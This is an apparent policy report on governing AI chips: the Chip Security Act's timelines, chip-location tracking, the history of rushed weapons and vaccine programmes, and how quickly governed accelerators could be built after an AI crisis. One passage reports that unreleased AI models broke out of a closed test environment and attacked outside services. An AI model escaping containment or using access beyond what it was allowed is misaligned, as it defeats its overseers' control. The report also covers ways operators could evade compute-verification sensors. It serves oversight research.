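As introduced in Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location check on exported AI chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft left more intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip down, for later study. The 180-day deadline was close to IAPS's estimate of the time needed for the engineering alone, so it left almost no time to write the rules.

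Drafts filed with the House Rules Committee that summer gave chip companies a year, instead of 180 days, before they had to report suspected smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a slower version of the whole bill in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares that version with the original.

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
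|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a basic mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Companies must report diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger features | 1 year | 2 years |
| Commerce requires stronger features it judges appropriate | mandatory | optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

Stronger features might therefore arrive four years after the law, or not at all. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner.

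The requirement itself also became looser. A June 2026 amendment by Bill Huizenga, the bill's Republican sponsor in the House, defines a "chip security mechanism" so broadly that periodic audits of a data centre would count, as would a signed assurance from an American company that keeps control of its chips (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Commerce could therefore meet the deadline without changing any chips. Rehman objects that the text does not require inspections to be random or at short notice, so a smuggler might have time to move chips before the auditors arrived.

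Huizenga's text also states that it does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The basic mechanism must use techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. The Pentagon successfully used a similar rule for the MRAP armoured trucks, buying only proven technology. This requirement makes a one-year deadline realistic, but it also means the first version will be no stronger than what companies can already do.

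Procedure would take up most of the year. Commerce would have 210 days to study the options and report to Congress, and another 60 to propose rules. The final rule and the requirement are both due within one year, so if Commerce used all its time, companies would have to prepare their firmware before they knew exactly what it had to do. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the department would need about ten more full-time staff, at a total cost of $12 million by 2031.

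The Chip Security Act addresses the problem of endless testing by requiring Commerce, when it assesses stronger security features, to estimate what it would cost to defeat them at scale. That estimate is more useful than a verdict on whether a chip is secure. If breaking a check costs $1,000 a chip, a smuggler will treat it as an ordinary expense, but at $100,000 a chip, smuggling would probably become unprofitable. A state trying to evade a treaty might still pay that much.

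### Whether the industry could do it

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor who once designed chips as a physicist, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could do it, though never in writing. The Argentine news site Infobae, which relays the interview, reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

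Other accounts of Nvidia's position conflict. Former congressional staff told the news site Semafor that in 2025 Nvidia had said such tracking would take entirely new technology and be easy to deceive, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigned for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". None of this is strong evidence of what Nvidia's engineers believed, because people with a stake in the bill relayed it.

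Nvidia's products are better evidence. In December 2025 the company presented Fleet Intelligence, a program that customers install to monitor their chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the program estimates where chips are from data about them and from network delays. It became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), and supports three generations of Nvidia accelerators, with cryptographic attestation on the two newest. On 30 November Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it. The program already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

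This makes it hard to argue that locating chips is infeasible. It is fairer to call the technology untested against smugglers, because Nvidia built Fleet Intelligence for customers who want to track their own equipment. The company has not said how it will verify locations in an audit, and the number of chips covered doesn't show how well the program would work against a smuggler. The trade associations wanted proof that the technology works worldwide before Congress required it. The Action Fund replied that nobody can prove this without deploying it.

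In September 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published the analysis *Tracking AI Chips*. According to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Infobae, they found that having chips answer a signal was the cheapest option in the bill. The magazine also describes this option as the hardest to evade. If both points are right, Commerce would have little reason to rely on paperwork or inspections alone.

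Companies also had a commercial objection that recalls Clipper. Foreign customers may distrust a chip that reports to Washington and buy from Chinese suppliers instead. Chinese officials questioned the security of Nvidia's chips after the bill appeared. But reply times don't reveal the customer's data or the chip's exact position, and in 2025 Chinese accelerators were still well behind Nvidia's in quality and supply.

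### The bill in December 2026

The bill gained momentum in November 2026 amid a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under criminal investigation for suspected chip smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Senate had already included the Chip Security Act in its version of the annual defence bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported. The scandal made the measure politically harder to remove, as had happened to another chip export bill in 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it.

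On 4 December 2026, Maggie Eastland reported in the Business Standard that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include the Act in the final defence package, with minimal changes. Negotiators had not yet released the text, and Congress still had to pass the package. Enactment looked likely because Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

If the President signed the Chip Security Act in mid-December with the deadlines in Huizenga's text, Commerce would have to require a basic mechanism by December 2027, 31 months after the bill's introduction. The first assessment of stronger features would be due in December 2028, and Commerce could take until December 2030 to require them. Huizenga's text applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad but exempts chips in the United States, so the rules would leave out much of the installed base.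 Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect.

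## Which stages shrank across the cases, and how far the evidence can be trusted

The table compares the main crash programmes. "Useful quantity" is a judgement. For bombers it is 150, which was enough to start a campaign, and for vaccines it is 300 million doses, which was the programme's own goal.

| Case | Clock starts | Working design? | Time to useful quantity | Shrank most | Shrank least | Main cost |
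|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships | January 1941, programme announced | Yes | About 24 months, to mass output | Building each hull | Opening new yards | Cracked hulls |
| B-29 bomber | November 1939, request to develop it | No | 53 months, to 150 combat-ready aircraft | Gap between first flight and production | Making the engine reliable | Crashes and rebuilt aircraft |
| Proximity fuze | August 1940, work begins | No | 27 months, to the first 5,000 shells sent to the Pacific | Move from testing to production | Making parts survive firing | 1.8 million fuzes used in tests |
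| Covid-19 vaccines | January 2020, sequence published | No, but the key research existed | About 15 months, to 300 million US doses | Pauses between trial phases | Safety follow-up | Nearly 400 million doses destroyed |
| British ventilators | March 2020, appeal to industry | Yes, for the main models | 3½ months, to 12,300 machines | Approval | Developing new designs | £113 million on unused designs, parts and space |
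| MRAP trucks | February 2007, production approved | Yes | 8 months, to 1,300 vehicles | Production ramp | The decision, which had already taken 24 months | Five makes to maintain |
| US artillery shells | Early 2022, expansion begins | Yes | More than 4 years, target still unmet | Raising output at existing plants | Building new factories | $533 million on a plant with no usable output |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño chip | Mid-2024, first hiring | No | 41 months planned, to most of the output | Design | Production after tape-out | Not public |

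Ventilators, armoured trucks and Liberty ships started from a working design and took 3½ to 24 months. The fuze, the AI chip and the bomber had no working design to start from and took 27 to 53 months. Shells are an exception because the Army had a design but too few factories. The largest savings came from building many units at once and cutting the waits between stages. Jalapeño was the only case in which most of the time saved came from the design stage.

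Eight well-known cases are a weak basis for a general rule, so it helps to compare them with research on larger groups of projects.

### What it costs to go faster

*The Weapons Acquisition Process* (Peck and Scherer, 1962) drew on case studies of twelve weapons programmes and seven commercial products. It argued that sponsors can shorten a schedule by adding people, overlapping steps or trying several approaches at once, but that with each method, every further cut in time costs more than the last.

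Very slow projects are an exception because they pay for staff and offices for longer than necessary. Scherer (2011) recalls in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* that General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, went further and insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest.

Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, used a model of trial and error to show why haste is expensive. Suppose a team can try 60 approaches, each costing $1,000 and having a 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The team could try all 60 at once, or it could try them in batches and stop after the first success. For N approaches in T equal batches, where M is the cost of each approach and q its chance of failure:

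expected cost = (N × M ÷ T) × (1 + q^(N/T) + q^(2N/T) + … up to T terms)

The table applies this formula to the 60 approaches.

| Periods allowed | Approaches in each period | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | $21,100 |
| 6 | 10 | $23,800 |
| 3 | 20 | $29,700 |
| 2 | 30 | $36,400 |
| 1 | 60 | $60,000 |

Cutting the schedule from twelve periods to six adds only $2,700 to the cost, but cutting it from two to one adds $23,600. The added cost is even larger if the team can learn from each failure, because a team that tries everything at once can't use what it learns.

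Pursuing a second approach can save both time and money. Scherer's 2011 paper retells an example that the economist Richard Nelson published in 1961. In it, a prototype fighter costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design is good and needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor design needs another $100 million and 50 months. Building one prototype gives an expected total of $90 million and 58 months. Building two at once and finishing the better one gives $88 million and about 51 months, because the second prototype adds $10 million but cuts the expected cost of finishing by $12 million. A third prototype saves about four more months but raises the expected total to about $91 million.

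The trade-off between time and cost is much harder to measure in real projects because, as Scherer noted in 1966, researchers usually can't run the same project twice at different speeds. *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1971) compared how long 29 product innovations took with how long they should have taken to maximise profit. The comparison depended on managers' own estimates being right.

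A much larger study seems to give Schriever some support. In *Time compression (dis)economies*, Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018) examined 459 oil and gas investment projects from 1997 to 2010. They estimated that building a month faster would have cut the cost of a project by $6.3 million on average, and going faster would have raised costs in only 12% of the projects. Most of these companies apparently worked more slowly than was efficient. A government could therefore expect the first months it cuts from a peacetime schedule to be cheap, but the result is much weaker evidence about a programme already working at full speed.

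### Overlapping development and production

Most research on concurrency concerns American weapons. In 1977 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed 62 programmes dating back to 1940. It found no correlation between concurrency and whether a programme met its goals for cost, schedule and performance, and it recommended more concurrency. But *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass, 1988), a Congressional Budget Office study, notes that the Board did not publish detailed data or definitions.

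Glass examined 14 weapons that entered full-scale development in the 1970s. The study measured concurrency as the share of the initial field-testing period that was scheduled to come after production was approved.

| Concurrency | Programmes | Average share of testing after approval | Average unit cost, as % of plan | Average delay, as % of planned length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 79% | 288% | about 50% |
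| Medium | 5 | 45% | 233% | 71% |
| Low | 5 | 15% | 193% | 59% |

Concurrency accounted for about 14% of the variation in cost growth and almost none of the variation in delay. With so few programmes, even the link to cost could easily be due to chance. Individual results varied widely. The Copperhead guided artillery shell, a highly concurrent programme, cost more than five times its planned price and arrived 41 months late. But the CH-53 helicopter had the longest delay relative to plan, and its plan had put all the testing before production.

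*Design Build Concurrency* (Birchler, Groo and Christle, 2009), a study for the US Navy by the research organisation CNA, measured concurrency by how much of a programme's development funding fell in the same years as its production funding, rather than by test dates. Across 28 programmes, neither planned nor actual concurrency predicted cost growth. The study also looked for a middle level of concurrency at which costs were lowest, but found none. In one comparison, programmes that planned very little concurrency did worse than those that planned a lot.

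This measure is crude. As Birchler and colleagues acknowledge, a shipyard can safely start on the mast while engineers are still developing a few engine-room parts, yet this overlap would count as concurrency in the funding figures. The figures would also leave out a real danger, such as a ship waiting for a radar that another programme is developing.

The Government Accountability Office was more critical in *Weapon Systems* (1990), its testimony to Congress. It cited advanced weapons that had gone into production before critical tests and then failed to perform as intended. It concluded that the Pentagon could no longer afford to develop and produce expensive weapons at the same time without knowing early whether they worked.

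GAO was citing its own reports on particular weapons, and auditors tend to look at programmes already in trouble. Birchler and colleagues studied only programmes that had reached service so, as they point out, their sample would have left out the worst cases if concurrency had led to cancellations. The average harm from concurrency may therefore be greater than the statistical studies suggest and smaller than GAO's examples imply.

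Researchers also disagree about whether late programmes cost more. Williamson reviews the conflicting results in *A Systems Estimation Approach to Cost, Schedule, and Quantity Outcomes* (2014). Peck and Scherer found a correlation of 0.57 between delays and cost overruns. Drezner and Smith found no such relationship in their RAND study, *An Analysis of Weapon System Acquisition Schedules* (1990). In 1989 Tyson and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses named growth in the development schedule as one of the main causes of cost growth. They also found that doubling the time taken to produce the same number of weapons added 7 to 10 percentage points to cost growth, so a government that buys slowly to spread the expense may pay more overall.

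Factors outside a programme can hide the effect of its schedule. McNicol, also at the Institute for Defense Analyses, studied unit costs in 151 programmes started between 1970 and 2007. The funding climate strongly influenced cost growth, while changes in the Pentagon's purchasing rules had no consistent effect.

These weapons studies don't measure how much time concurrency saved, which is the most important question. They measure delay against each programme's own plan. A concurrent programme that plans to take four years and takes five therefore looks worse than a sequential one that plans to take seven and finishes on time, even though the concurrent programme delivers two years sooner.

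*Measuring the Effectiveness of Overlapping Development Activities* (Terwiesch and Loch, 1999) examined completion times in 140 electronics projects and found that overlapping the stages helped more when a team could resolve its main uncertainties early. This fits two of the cases in the table. The Marine Corps blew up sample MRAPs before placing its large orders, while the Air Corps ordered more than 1,600 B-29s before establishing that the engine was safe.

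### Hurried programmes that failed

The well-known crash programmes are mostly those that succeeded. Suppose governments launch 20 and only five deliver quickly. A historian who studies those five will find large budgets, overlapping stages and determined leaders, but the other 15 may have had all of these too.

Glass's own history has this slant. Its examples of wartime concurrency include the depth charge, radar, the proximity fuze and the atomic bomb, all of which worked. The failures come from peacetime:

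- The US Army wanted the DIVAD anti-aircraft gun quickly because its existing weapons were inadequate. Production began well before testing was complete, and the tests then raised doubts about whether the gun was effective, especially at long range. The programme ended in August 1985, after the Army had bought 146 guns.
- The MBT-70 tank could not meet its goals for cost, schedule or performance. The Army replaced it with a less ambitious version, the XM-803, which also ended in cancellation, in 1972.
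- The Air Force brought forward the C-5 cargo aircraft's entry into service from 1972 to 1969. In July 1969, six months after the Air Force agreed to buy a second batch, the wings developed cracks, and repairing them was expensive. The aircraft survived, but the haste had not produced a sound one by the date that justified it.

Some wartime programmes failed too. German engineers worked on proximity fuzes for more than a decade without getting one into service. Wars may still produce more genuine successes, because governments tolerate costs and defects that would end a peacetime project. The Navy accepted a fuze that failed almost half the time, which a peacetime buyer might have cancelled.

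### Flattering dates and missing comparisons

The choice of starting date can change a programme's measured length more than any method of saving time. The MRAPs' eight months become 32 if counted from the first request. The end date is just as flexible. Weapons programmes usually count as ready when the first unit has its equipment and training, but Glass notes that officials sometimes changed a programme's definition of readiness along the way, so a programme could meet its deadline by lowering the standard it had to meet. The Pentagon said such changes were unusual.

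Analysts also rarely know how long the same product would have taken without the urgency. The estimate that concurrency brought the B-29 into service in four years instead of five compares the actual schedule with an expected one. Glass suggested that the Pentagon prepare a second plan, without concurrency, for its most important concurrent programmes and update it as the work went on. Congress had already required paired estimates of this kind for multiyear contracts, which let analysts work out how much those contracts saved.

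Comparisons of a single stage are more reliable, especially within one organisation. For example, one vaccine company cut a review from perhaps six months to three weeks. The comparison of Penlon's ventilator output before and after March 2020 is even more reliable, because the company had records of both periods.

### Which conclusions hold up

The limits on speed are the most trustworthy finding. Selecting famous successes and choosing flattering dates both make crash programmes look faster than they usually are. If even the famous programmes had to wait for new factories or for side effects to appear, a typical one would probably wait at least as long.

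Making more of an existing product also seems to be faster than developing a new one, if suitable factories exist. The MRAP took longer than the fuze when counted from the first request, but most of that time was spent on making decisions rather than engineering.

The evidence doesn't support a general figure for how much urgency shortens a whole programme, or show whether concurrency is safe or reckless on average. The studies find at most a weak link between concurrency and cost, though Copperhead and DIVAD show how badly concurrency can go in a particular case.

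Backing several designs helped with vaccines and the fuze's vacuum tubes, but not with the B-29 and its backup, the B-32. Nelson's example suggests one reason for the difference. A second design is worth the money when a cheap early test can show which one to finish, but the Air Corps had to build and fly both bombers before it learned much about either.

The cases also differ in how much testing a government could skip. Britain authorised Penlon's ventilator within weeks, whereas vaccine companies still ran large trials. Penlon was adapting a machine that doctors already used, and a hospital could switch off a faulty one. Nobody could remove a vaccine after injection, and healthy people would accept much less risk than patients who could not breathe.

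## Could governed accelerators be rushed after an AI crisis?

If an AI system caused a disaster and the major governments agreed to require a check on how owners use AI chips, the time needed to introduce it would depend on where engineers put it. They could add it to the firmware of existing chips, attach devices to the circuit boards or network cables, seal each chip in a case with a second processor, or design the check into the silicon.

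How strong the check must be depends on who will attack it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts attackers by their resources. Companies dodging a licence fee or a reporting rule would mostly look for flaws in the software. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack the chip physically, for example by measuring its power use to work out a secret key. A government could go further and rewire a chip's circuits in a laboratory. Nobody could do that economically to thousands of chips, so Ansari considers it more serious if government agents secretly add a flaw during design or manufacturing that ends up in every chip.

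### Firmware

A firmware update could make a chip prove its identity and rough location, or slow it down when its licence expires. In one proposal Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance. Nvidia's H100 also has counters that record how many operations it performs, so firmware might report how much computing a customer has done. But Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and Ansari rates them the weakest basis for metering use when the owner wants to cheat.

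In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart estimate that firmware licences would take 1 to 3 years and location checks 2 to 4 years. IAPS thought location checks might take only six months. The estimates probably differ because IAPS was thinking of smugglers, while Scher and Thiergart imagine rival governments spending billions of dollars to cheat. For cooperative customers, the work has already gone faster than Scher and Thiergart estimated, with Nvidia releasing its chip-tracking program, Fleet Intelligence, 18 months after their report appeared.

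Scher and Thiergart think firmware licences on existing chips are very unlikely to withstand a government's attempts to bypass them, though security cameras in the data centre could help. Owners can also avoid the licence check by declining the update, because old firmware keeps working. Manufacturers can prevent this on new chips by shipping them with the check installed and blocking a return to earlier versions.

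### Devices outside the chip

Inspectors could also measure what goes in and out of the chip without modifying it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps that would intercept the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with what the operator says the chips were doing. Power meters and similar sensors would show roughly how much computing a data centre had done. If the declared jobs accounted for only half of it, inspectors would ask about the rest.

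A treaty could also limit the connections between chips. Training a large model usually takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange large updates, whereas a few dozen or a few hundred can answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow links between them. The slow links could carry text answers, but training updates would move over them too slowly. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code.

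They think this would take less than a year because it uses existing network equipment. The limits might block some legitimate work, such as generating video. Better training methods could also get around the limits. Ansari cites one project that trained a model with computers that synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

Operators could also try to fool sensors. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a government might hide training by running it about 20% slower. They propose letting inspectors briefly read the code while recording the data centre's power use. Afterwards, the inspectors would monitor only the power pattern and ask to see the code again if it changed.

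In the Oxford University report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think focused teams might design, build and deploy devices outside the chip in as little as several months. Such devices rarely need the newest manufacturing process, so rival countries could make them together in an older factory. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious. They expect that making enough sensors for the world's high-performance AI chips, of which there were probably a few million in 2024, could take many months or a couple of years.

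These devices could work even against a government, but only if inspectors had regular access to the site, since an operator could otherwise run a cable around the tap.

### Sealed cases

Several researchers favour a design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A second processor sits beside the AI chip and controls its connections to the outside world. This processor could check licences, count operations, sample the AI chip's memory or restrict which other chips it can connect to. A sealed case surrounds both, and if someone breaks in, the device erases its keys or disables the chip. The rules are software on the second processor, so governments could change them without replacing hardware.

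Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take 1 to 2 years to develop a version of FlexHEG that technicians could fit to existing chips, and another year to make and install it. But their detailed table gives 2 to 5 years for the full design, so the shorter estimate presumably covers an early version. The second processor can be far slower than the AI chip, which makes it simpler to design and easier to mass-produce. FlexHEG's designers, whom Ansari quotes, are confident that some variant is feasible but say early versions may have to compromise on security. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the second processor would slow the accelerator.

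The case would be easier to build if it only had to be tamper-evident instead of tamper-proof. Ansari thinks this is the right standard against governments and compares it to the seals and cameras that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors put on nuclear material. A government might get into a few cases unnoticed, but it would struggle to open thousands without leaving a trace. Technicians would still have to find and get access to every existing chip before fitting a case.

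### A new die

Building the check into the die would protect it best in the long run but would take longest. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie that scatters 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each controlling circuitry the chip needs to work. At 40,000 transistors a block, they would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough if each block also has to resist power measurements and sudden voltage changes.

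According to Ansari, CNAS estimates 18 months to 4 years for the technical work and another 4 years for wide deployment, or 5½ to 8 years in all. Scher and Thiergart estimate 2 to 5 years, including the time for new chips to become a significant share of the world's computing power.

The table puts the four levels side by side. The third column is a judgement that applies Ansari's categories of attacker.

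| Where the check goes | What it could verify | Whom it might stop | Published lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Identity, rough location, a valid licence | Companies and ordinary smugglers | 6 months (IAPS) to 4 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Devices outside the chip | Whether declared work matches network traffic or power use | Governments too, if inspectors can watch the site | Several months (Harack and colleagues) to 3 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
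| Sealed case with second processor | Compliance with rules that governments can update | Most attackers outside government; governments would risk leaving traces | 1 to 3 years for an early version, 2 to 5 for the full design (Scher and Thiergart) |
| New die | Much the same, with stronger protection | Governments too, if all sides trust the design and the factory | 2 to 5 years (Scher and Thiergart) or 5½ to 8 (CNAS, as Ansari reports it) |

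### How far to trust the estimates

These figures are all estimates, and none comes from an engineering team that has completed the work. Scher and Thiergart read the literature and talked to experts, but they call most of their numbers quick, preliminary estimates in which they have low confidence. They assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they describe their assumptions as very optimistic. The CNAS figure is also a judgement.

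Harack and colleagues conclude that countries could verify rules about computing in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. They deliberately assume that cheating will be easy and secrecy important, which makes the conclusion more robust, but it still depends on governments wanting to verify the rules. Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms from published work but took the lead times from CNAS, so the paper does not estimate them independently. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and listed unsolved problems. They expect that cheats could get around both the on-chip checks and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress on those problems.

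The estimates are also less independent than they look. Onni Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS and Oxford reports, and Aaron Scher co-wrote both the MIRI and Oxford reports. Mauricio Baker, the lead author of the interview study, gave Scher and Thiergart feedback on their draft. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that barely 50 people work in the field worldwide, and calls even that count optimistic. If several reports give an estimate of "a few years", they may be repeating one another's guesses.

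### A new die from three starting points

The published ranges are wide partly because they don't specify how much work is already finished at the start. The next table breaks the development of a new die into stages. The manufacturing figures are based on durations for recent AI chips, including OpenAI's Jalapeño, and the rest are assumptions. "Urgent" means that cost is not a constraint and the factory gives the chip priority.

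| Stage | Usual months | Urgent months | What could save time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, and a prototype of the security circuit | 18 | 12 | Several teams trying different designs |
| Building the circuit into an accelerator and checking the result | 12 | 9 | More engineers, and an existing accelerator to start from |
| Masks, wafers and packaging | 8 | 6 | Hot lots |
| Testing samples, including attacks by outsiders | 6 | 4 | More teams attacking at once |
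| Raising output to useful volume | 12 | 8 | Starting production before the tests end |

A company with a tested design would need only the last three stages. A company with a working prototype of the security circuit, but no accelerator to put it in, would need the last four.

| Position when the crisis comes | Usual months | Urgent months | Urgent, with one respin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested design, ready for the factory | 26 | 18 | 24 |
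| Prototype only | 38 | 27 | 33 |
| Nothing | 56 | 39 | 45 |

Urgency shortens the timeline by about 30% from each starting point. A single respin cancels six months of that saving, not counting the time to find the flaw. Manufacturing shortens by only two months because hot lots save only waiting time. Cutting testing from six months of attacks to four is a less certain saving than the others, because the shorter test may miss flaws that the longer one would have found.

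In this example, a company with a tested design, working at its usual pace, would finish in 26 months, a month before a crash programme that started from a prototype. Slightly different assumptions could reverse that order. But preparation would matter a great deal under any plausible numbers, because it removes whole stages from the schedule, while urgency only shortens the stages that remain.

The timing also depends on Nvidia's release schedule, since it plans to follow Rubin with Feynman in 2028. If a crisis came at the end of 2026, governed chips would not be available in useful volume until mid-2028, even on the 18-month schedule. With most of Feynman's design already settled, its designers would have to choose between delaying it to add governance features and waiting for the next generation.

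All of these schedules start once governments have agreed on what the chip must do. The Chip Security Act, which requires much less than a new die, took 19 months after its introduction to come close to passing. Congress would presumably move faster in a crisis, but a 19-month delay would more than double the shortest schedule in the table.

### Replacing the chips already in use

Once every new accelerator is governed, the old ones remain. Suppose the world's installed computing power grows g-fold each year and nobody retires old chips. After T years the total is g^T times what it was at the start, and the ungoverned part has not changed. So:

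governed share = 1 − g^(−T)

| Growth per year (g) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (purchases stop) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 3 | 67% | 89% | 96% |
| 4 | 75% | 94% | 98% |

Ansari cites an estimate that the computing power used to train leading AI models has doubled about every six months, or fourfold a year. The total computing power of installed chips has probably grown more slowly, because a company can also enlarge a training run by using more of the chips it already owns or running them for longer. Growth of two- or threefold a year is a more cautious assumption. Retiring old chips would raise the governed share of the total, and new chips that escaped the rules would lower it.

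The published estimates differ so much partly because they cover different amounts of deployment. CNAS allows 4 years for deployment, after which 94% of computing power would be governed if the total doubles each year. Scher and Thiergart count only until new chips make up a significant share of the total, which could take a year or two.

Rushing governed accelerators into production would help only if people kept buying chips. A frightened government might ban new data centres, or investors might stop paying for them. The governed share of installed chips would then stay at zero however good the new design was, and only changes to existing hardware would help.

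Even a high share of governed chips may not be enough. If the total stock triples each year, the ungoverned 11% that remains after two years is the world's entire stock from the day governed chips took over. Those old chips could do more than they could on that day, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that this efficiency improves about threefold a year. At that rate, after two years the old chips could do work that would have needed nine times as many at the start.

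How much this matters depends on which AI systems governments fear. If the danger comes from whichever systems are the most advanced, the owners of governed chips would have most of the computing power and would probably stay ahead. If it comes from any system above a fixed level of ability, such as one that can help design a biological weapon, the old chips become more dangerous each year. Scattering them among many owners would only partly reduce the danger. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, small by current standards, on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections.

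A programme for new chips would therefore need a second programme to find existing chips and then fit them with cases, monitor them or shut them down. Scher and Thiergart want governments to start tracking existing chips now, and to encourage small owners such as universities to keep theirs in large shared data centres.

### What is different from a war

In the Second World War, each side built weapons for itself and hid them from the enemy, as the Allies did with the proximity fuze. Governed accelerators under an international agreement would have to be largely open to the other side, because China and the United States would each have to trust chips designed in the other country.

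Harack and colleagues explain that chips are hard to verify because chip companies guard their designs closely, and because nobody can check the whole structure of a chip made on the most advanced process without destroying it. A rival could take samples apart, but would still have to trust that the other chips were the same. Baker and colleagues write that a reliable method for comparing a scanned chip with its published design still has to be developed.

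More money could speed up that research but could not make governments accept the result, and a rushed design would give suspicious governments more reason to refuse. Many countries would also object to a switch that let Washington turn off their data centres. One proposal would require a majority of participating governments to approve a shutdown, but according to Ansari nobody has worked out the details.

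Unlike the wartime shipyards and aircraft plants, Taiwan's chip factories are outside American jurisdiction. The Taiwanese government might well cooperate after an AI disaster, but the whole programme would then depend on factories that a separate conflict could shut, since China claims the island as its territory.

A crisis could also take away some of the tools that have made chip design faster. Engineers used AI models to help design Jalapeño. If the disaster involved similar models, governments or the companies might restrict their use. Even if the models remained available, few people would want an AI under suspicion to help design the circuit meant to restrain it.

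The events of July 2026 are a small example of how AI companies respond to a crisis. IFP describes how several unreleased OpenAI models together broke out of a closed test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned such run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins by its own models on 30 July, stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

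The companies could act within weeks because they were changing their own procedures on computers they controlled. These pauses also left earlier models available to chip designers, but a broader ban might not do so.

While they waited for better chips, governments could also use cruder measures, such as sending inspectors to data centres, installing cameras, questioning staff or cutting the power. Scher and Thiergart think most of these would take less than a year. IFP warns that, without better verification technology, an agreement to slow AI development could in practice become an agreement to stop it. A shutdown would remove the immediate danger, but hospitals, banks and other businesses that relied on AI would press for an early restart. That pressure could speed up work on governed chips or persuade governments to accept weak ones.

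### Reasons it might go quickly

Some conditions are better than in earlier emergencies. The Liberty ship programme had to build new yards and train thousands of recruits. A government that wanted governed accelerators would have to deal with only a handful of chip designers and, by Scher and Thiergart's count, fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced AI chips. CNAS notes that a few countries, all American allies or partners, control the supply chain for these chips. Those countries could require a security feature in every such chip without first persuading the rest of the world.

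Much of the technology for governed accelerators already exists, so designers would be strengthening features instead of inventing them. A governed chip could also use the factory capacity of the chip it replaces, an advantage artillery shells lacked.

Money would be a minor obstacle. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for developing verification prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, and that a rack of current AI hardware costs over $3 million. Those sums are large for a university but small for a chip company or a government. AI-assisted design could shorten the early stages further if the tools were still available after the crisis.

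The shortage of people would be harder to fix. Chip companies employ thousands of engineers who could move to the project, and many already understand the accelerator. Far fewer people know how to protect a chip from its owner. If only about 50 people work on verifying AI computing, a crash programme would spend its first months having them train others.

These advantages help most when the United States and its allies want chips for their own data centres and exports, because they can choose a design, accept some risk and improve the next generation. The advantages would help much less under an agreement with China, because both sides would have to inspect the design and probably the factory. For such an agreement, external devices made jointly on an older process look more promising in the first few years than a new die, even though the devices need inspectors on site.

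### Preparing before a crisis

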